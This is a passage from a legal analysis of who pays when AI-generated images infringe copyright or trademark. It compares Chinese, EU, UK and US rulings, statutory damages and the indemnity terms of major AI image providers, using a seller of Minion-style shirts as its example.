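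The court considered the company's fault only in deciding damages. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services require providers to respect intellectual property and make them responsible as producers of online content. The court found that the company had no channel for complaints, did not warn users about infringement and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. It ordered the company to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, and to filter prompts well enough that ordinary use would no longer produce images of Ultraman. It refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company had not trained the model.

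In the Hangzhou case, a platform let users train small add-ons, known as LoRA models, that teach an image generator a particular character or style. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained add-ons on them and shared the results. The Hangzhou Internet Court found that the platform had not directly infringed, because the users decided what to generate and who would see it, and the platform neither uploaded the pictures nor published the results. The court also accepted that a provider can't fully control what users enter or generate and has no general duty to screen everything in advance.

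The court then asked whether the platform was at fault for contributing to its users' infringement. According to Ran and colleagues, it considered the nature of the service, the fame of the work and how obvious the infringement was, the potential for infringement to spread, the business model and whether the platform had taken reasonable precautions. Based on these factors, it found that the platform had not taken enough care and was liable for contributory infringement. It ordered the platform to stop the infringement and pay 30,000 yuan, about $4,200. It refused to make the platform delete everything related to Ultraman, because users might study or enjoy their stored pictures without sharing them, and licensees might use the platform too. A higher court upheld the decision in December 2024.

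The two courts may disagree less than their different labels for liability suggest. In Guangzhou the service supplied the character, while in Hangzhou users supplied it, as students had supplied Barkley's materials to Quizlet. Contributory liability fits more naturally when users supply the work. But the Hangzhou court's finding of fault goes further than US law. Under *Cox*, a copyright owner would need evidence that the platform had encouraged infringement, because a general platform for training add-ons has many lawful uses.

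Chinese courts have also been willing to treat a user as the author of an AI picture. In *Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun*, the user had repeatedly changed his prompts and settings and selected among the results, and the court decided that the picture expressed his own choices. A user who controlled the model closely enough to own the copyright would find it hard to argue that she had no part in any copying. The seller with the seven-word prompt probably doesn't own the copyright, but she could probably make that argument more easily.

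| Ruling | What the user supplied | Who was responsible for the output |
|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich, 2025 (under appeal) | The title of the song | OpenAI, directly |
| *GEMA v. Suno*, Munich, 2026 (not final) | Lyrics, title and musical style | Suno, directly |
| *Getty v. Stability*, London, 2025 | Prompts that did not ask for a watermark | Stability, for the trademark infringement |
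| Ultraman, Guangzhou, 2024 | Prompts about the character | The website, directly |
| Ultraman, Hangzhou, 2024 | Pictures of the character, for training an add-on | Users directly, and the platform for contributing |

### The shirt itself

In Europe, liability is easier to establish for printing the Minion than for generating it. The German Federal Court of Justice has held that the maker of a copy is whoever technically produces it. Under that rule, a company that runs the press makes the copy on the shirt, regardless of who chose the design or whether an employee looked at it. A site like Redbubble, which sends its orders to contractors, can argue that it made no copy, so the rights owner would need to show that the site sold the shirt or, for a trademark, that it used the mark in the way *Louboutin* describes.

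EU law also gives copyright owners the exclusive right to distribute their work. In *Syed* (2018), a Stockholm shopkeeper sold clothes with unlicensed rock-music designs and kept more of them in storage. The Court of Justice held that the stored clothes could infringe too, if he intended to sell them. A print-on-demand company is less likely to be liable for stored goods, because it stores blank shirts and prints a design only after someone buys one.

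The hosting exemption is unlikely to help with the printed shirts. It covers stored information, and the Digital Services Act's preamble says the regulation does not affect the rules on products sold through an online service. This is much the same division as in *Zazzle*, between the images a company displays and the goods it makes.

A printer accused of infringing a logo might cite *Frisdranken Industrie Winters v. Red Bull* (2011). Winters filled cans with drinks for another company, which supplied the cans already bearing names and designs that resembled Red Bull's. The Court of Justice held that Winters had not used the marks, because it had only carried out a technical part of the production and had no interest in how the cans looked. A company that prints other people's files for a fee could make a similar argument. But the printer puts the sign on the goods itself, which Winters did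 not do, and EU trademark law lists affixing a sign to goods among the uses an owner can prohibit. The argument is even weaker for a company that also sells the goods in its own name.

### A provider that knew and a printer that checked

Suppose Universal writes to an image service about the Minions, and the service does nothing. In Germany, on the Munich court's approach, the service would already be directly liable for images made from simple prompts. The letter would mainly help to show fault, which German law requires for damages. The letter would matter much more if a user provoked the picture and so became its maker. A court could then apply *YouTube and Cyando* and hold the service liable for public communication because it knew about the problem and took no reasonable measures. Courts in other EU countries may take a different approach until the Court of Justice rules.

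In England the letter would help Universal argue that the service had authorised its users' copying. That argument would be strongest if the service kept full control of the model and had no filter. In China, under the Guangzhou approach, the service would be liable with or without the letter, and a court would consider its inaction when setting damages. Under the Hangzhou approach the letter would be good evidence of fault, though the service might have to take precautions even without one because Minions are so famous. In the US, by contrast, a provider that merely ignores such a letter isn't contributorily liable after *Cox*.

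A print company that checks designs but misses a Minion character would still be liable for the shirt in Germany and England, since neither requires knowledge for direct copying. The rule on voluntary checks in the EU's Digital Services Act would protect the company only as host of the shop page, and only if its staff were looking for illegal content. The UK has kept a version of the older EU hosting exemption but did not adopt the Act, so an English company would have to rely on the reasoning about detection software in *YouTube and Cyando*.

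Knowledge matters more for an English shop that resells printed shirts without making them. Selling an infringing copy in the course of business is a separate wrong there, and the shop is liable only if it knew or had reason to believe that the copy infringed. If an employee recognised the goggles, the shop could therefore be liable for shirts that somebody else had printed.

Under Chinese copyright law, a business that makes copies, such as a print company, is liable if it can't prove that it had lawful authorisation, and a distributor is liable if it can't prove a lawful source. A blur check proves neither, and a seller's promise that she owns the design would probably not prove authorisation from Universal. The most useful check for a Chinese printer is to ask for the licence before printing.

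## Damages, indemnities and who finally pays

The seller infringes whether she typed "Minion" into the prompt or didn't know the image copied a protected work, but what she knew can change how much a US court orders her to pay. Her contracts with the image service and the print company determine who can pass that sum on to whom, and their terms often depend on what she knew as well.

### What Universal can claim

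Under Section 504 of the Copyright Act (GovInfo), Universal can claim the money it lost, plus any profit the infringer made from the infringement that isn't already counted in that loss. It can instead claim statutory damages, which the court sets within fixed limits without proof of loss. Universal can choose between them at any time before final judgment.

To claim profits, Universal only has to prove the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer has to prove her expenses and any part of the profit that came from something other than the copied work. A seller who kept no record of her printing fees could lose her whole revenue.

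Under section 412, a copyright owner can claim statutory damages, and ask the court to add its lawyers' fees, only if it registered the work with the Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing it. Film studios routinely register their films, but the maker of a small video game may never have done so. That maker would have to register an American game before suing over it, and could then claim only its losses and the seller's profit.

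### Forty shirts

Suppose the seller sells forty shirts at $25 each and pays the print company $17 a shirt. Her revenue is $1,000 and her profit is $320. If Universal would have charged a 10% royalty, it has lost $100. Its losses and her profit total at most $420, so Universal would almost certainly choose statutory damages.

| Finding | Who has to prove it | Award for the Minion | Award per shirt |
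|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | Seller | $200 to $30,000 | $5 to $750 |
| Neither innocent nor wilful | Nobody | $750 to $30,000 | $18.75 to $750 |
| Wilful | Universal | $750 to $150,000 | $18.75 to $3,750 |

The court makes one award per work, however many copies the infringer sold, so the ranges would be the same for four thousand shirts. A second generated character from an unrelated film would add a second award. Because the award doesn't depend on the number of copies, the system is harsh on small sales. The ordinary minimum is more than twice the seller's profit, and only an award close to $200 would leave her any profit. Pixels earned $42.93 on the six Sid Avery photographs, and if it had lost, the ordinary minimum for six registered works would have been $4,500.

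The Act sets wide ranges and gives little guidance on where in them an award should fall. According to the House committee's report on the Act, reprinted on GovInfo below the section, a court may consider evidence of actual losses and profits. A court might therefore award an amount near the bottom of the range for forty shirts. The average award against Zazzle was much higher, but Zazzle was a much larger business.

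An innocent infringer "was not aware and had no reason to believe" that she was infringing. The seller may be able to show she wasn't aware, but the Minions are so famous that a court would probably find she had reason to believe it. Section 401(d) also generally prevents a defendant who had access to published copies with a copyright notice from using innocence to reduce damages. Universal's films carry notices, even though the generated picture doesn't. In 2010 the Fifth Circuit applied the matching rule for sound recordings to a teenager who had downloaded songs, because the CDs sold in shops carried notices even though her files didn't.

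A claim of innocent infringement is more realistic when the picture shows an obscure mascot. But the owner of an obscure mascot is less likely to have registered it in time, and without timely registration there is no statutory award to reduce. The $200 award is therefore probably rare.

A finding of wilful infringement would depend on evidence such as a prompt containing "Minion", or sales that continued after a letter from Universal. The print company's state of mind is a separate question, and its design checks may be evidence of it.

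If the seller and the print company are jointly liable for the same shirts, the court makes a single award, and Universal can collect all of it from either. *Statutory Damages* explains that owners can recover separate awards from infringers who aren't jointly liable. The seller and the print company made and sold the same goods together, so a joint award seems more likely for them. The provider had no part in the shirts and might owe a separate award for the picture.

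Lawyers' fees may matter more than any of these figures. Even a short federal lawsuit can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a court can order the loser to pay the winner's reasonable fees. A seller facing a $750 minimum therefore has a strong reason to settle for more than that.

### What the image services promise

An indemnity here is a promise to cover someone else's losses from an infringement claim. Large providers give one to many of their business customers. Individual subscribers usually get none, and some have to indemnify the provider.

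Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) give subscribers no promise that their pictures don't infringe. A subscriber must cover Midjourney's losses and legal fees from third-party claims "arising out of or relating to" her use of the service and its pictures. Midjourney limits its own liability to what she paid in the 12 months before the claim, which is $120 to $1,440 at its usual prices of $10 to $120 a month.

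In an earlier version of its terms, quoted in *Yes, you can be sued by Midjourney for copyright infringement*, Midjourney threatened to collect money from users who "knowingly infringe". The current indemnity has no such limit, so as worded it applies even to the seller who asked only for a cheerful yellow creature. Midjourney might have trouble enforcing it. California law governs the agreement, and under section 2773 of the state's Civil Code, a promise to indemnify someone for a future act is void if that person knows the act is unlawful. A subscriber could argue that Midjourney knew its conduct was unlawful after Disney's letter of December 2024. Midjourney, which denies infringing, would say that it believed its service was lawful.

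OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users, leave the risk of using outputs with the user. OpenAI limits its liability to 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Only a "business or organization" has to indemnify OpenAI, but a one-person shop might count as a business.

OpenAI protects its larger customers much better. Under its *Service terms* (2026), it covers infringement claims over outputs for Enterprise customers and for customers who connect their own software to its models through an API. The clause doesn't mention ChatGPT Business, a separate plan. The 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement put no cap on this cover.

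Google Cloud makes a similar promise for unmodified outputs from a published list of paid services, which includes its Imagen and Gemini models. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers with volume licences. By contrast, an earlier version of Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* gave consumers no assurance that their pictures were free of other people's rights.

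Adobe (2026) indemnifies only team and enterprise customers on two plans for images from its Firefly generator, up to $10,000 per image or claim. That would cover many ordinary awards over a single character, but perhaps not legal fees as well.

| Service | Who covers output claims | Cap on the provider's cover | Customer should have known | Customer altered the picture | Trademark claim over goods |
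|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | The user covers Midjourney | No cover | No cover | No cover | No cover |
| OpenAI, individual users | Business users cover OpenAI | No cover | No cover | No cover | No cover |
| OpenAI, API and Enterprise | OpenAI | None, in the 2025 agreement | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Google Cloud, listed paid services | Google | None in the clause itself | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
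| Microsoft, covered products | Microsoft | None in the clause itself | Excluded | Excluded if the change is likely to infringe | Excluded |
| Adobe Firefly, two plans | Adobe | $10,000 | No express exclusion | Excluded | Covered, with limits |

### How the exclusions apply to a shirt

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all exclude from their indemnities customers who knew or should have known that the output, or their use of it, was likely to infringe. Google once described a narrower exclusion, which Insurance Journal (2023) reported as covering users who "intentionally" created or used outputs to infringe. The seller didn't intend to infringe, so the narrower exclusion wouldn't have applied to her, but the broader one might, because she arguably should have recognised a Minion.

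A seller who had reason to suspect infringement is not an innocent infringer under the Copyright Act, so she loses the chance of a $200 award. She probably loses the provider's indemnity too, if it excludes customers who "should have known". The indemnity is therefore most secure for innocent infringers, who may owe the least, and unavailable to wilful ones, who may owe the most. A seller who fails to prove her innocence in court could still keep the indemnity, because a provider that relies on an exclusion would normally have to prove that it applies. Even an innocent seller would value the indemnity because it pays legal costs.

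Adobe's Firefly terms don't expressly exclude indemnity based on what the customer should have known, but they do exclude uses that break the terms, which forbid prompts intended to produce something substantially similar to a protected work. A user who typed "Minion" would probably lose the indemnity for that reason, while the seller with her seven vague words might keep it. For its Experience Cloud products, Adobe does exclude customers who should have known.

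OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also won't indemnify customers who disable or evade safeguards. If a service blocks the word "Minion" and a user describes the capsule shape and goggles to get round it, she has probably both lost her indemnity and given Universal evidence of wilfulness. OpenAI and Google also exclude customers who merely ignored a filter, and OpenAI excludes those who didn't use a relevant one.

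Printing the picture may itself take it outside the indemnity. OpenAI excludes outputs that the customer has combined with products or services from other suppliers. Read literally, this would exclude nearly all printed goods, since a T-shirt is such a product and printing is such a service. A customer could argue that the exclusion should apply only when the combination causes the infringement, and that the Minion infringes with or without the shirt. In the 2025 agreement, OpenAI limited a similar exclusion for its services to claims "to the extent arising from" the combination, but it used no such words for outputs. Adobe excludes combinations "with any other materials", any modification (even one made with its own software), and claims that arise from the context of use.

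The indemnities usually don't cover a logo on the creature's chest either, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft exclude trademark claims based on use in trade. Adobe does cover trademarks, but trademark infringement depends on what buyers believe about the goods, so Adobe might argue that the claim arose from the context in which the image was used.

The seller can also lose her indemnity after Universal writes to her. Google stops covering an output if the customer keeps using it after the owner gives notice. Adobe requires prompt notice of the claim and sole control of the defence, and forbids admissions without its consent. If the seller replied to Universal, "Sorry, I see now that it's a Minion", she might weaken her claim to the indemnity as well as her defence.

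A print company that builds an image generator into its design tools may be the AI provider's customer. If it uses OpenAI's API, its sellers are the "end users", and it can lose its indemnity if one of them should have known that a picture infringed. On Microsoft's configurable services, the company must also be able to show that it instructed the model not to infringe copyright and tested its product for copied material. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* add no other requirements for image models.

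### What the seller promises the print company

Print companies commonly require sellers to warrant that they have the rights to their designs and that the designs infringe nobody else's. Zazzle and Pixels, for example, made uploaders confirm that they had the rights. Companies often add an indemnity that makes the seller repay their losses if the warranty is false. A seller can give a false warranty without lying, so she may have to reimburse the print company even if a court finds that she infringed innocently.

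The seller with the yellow creature can't be sure that her promise is true, and the image service hasn't made her an equivalent one. Midjourney's terms make her the owner of her pictures, subject to other people's rights. OpenAI transfers whatever rights it has, "if any". A Midjourney subscriber who sells through a print company may therefore owe indemnities to both Midjourney and the print company and receive none.

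If the print company's reviewer recognised the Minion, knew that nobody had licensed it and sent it to press, the same California rule on known unlawful acts might defeat the company's indemnity claim against her, provided California law governed the contract. A warranty that the company knows to be false is also poor evidence that it took care, as Zazzle learned on appeal.

### Who is left with the bill

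None of these promises binds Universal, because it isn't a party to the contracts. It can still sue the print company, which can then claim against the seller under the indemnity. Universal can't normally enforce the seller's promise itself, but it has its own claim against her.

Suppose a court orders the seller and the print company jointly to pay $6,700 in damages and $30,000 in legal fees. Universal collects the whole $36,700 from the print company, which has the money. The company then seeks reimbursement from the seller, who made $320 on the shirts and has few other assets. It could withhold any earnings it still owes her, but those are also likely to be small. Unless it has insurance, it will pay nearly all of the $36,700 itself, for a shirt order that brought in $680.

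A seller's indemnity is worth little to the print company if she has no money, however broad its wording. A print company with thousands of small sellers effectively insures them against infringement claims. Checking designs before printing protects the company better than a longer warranty does.

A provider's indemnity may not protect the print company, because the provider usually promises it to its own customer. The print company can't claim under the seller's agreement with Google. If the seller asked Google to cover what she owed the print company, Google might object that this was a debt under a printing contract, not an infringement claim.

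If the seller went bankrupt, the print company would probably share whatever she had with her other creditors. Universal's claim might survive the bankruptcy, because US law preserves debts for "willful and malicious injury". But in 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that a finding of wilful copyright infringement doesn't automatically meet that standard, since such a finding can rest on recklessness. A seller who ignored obvious signs of infringement might therefore escape the debt, while one who set out to copy the Minion probably wouldn't.

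A provider can also run out of money, which is a remote risk with Google or Microsoft but a more serious one with a small image company. Its customers would probably all claim at about the same time, because a ruling that its model infringes would encourage rights owners to sue its users just as the provider was paying its own damages. A customer with an unlimited indemnity from a bankrupt provider would still owe Universal the full award.
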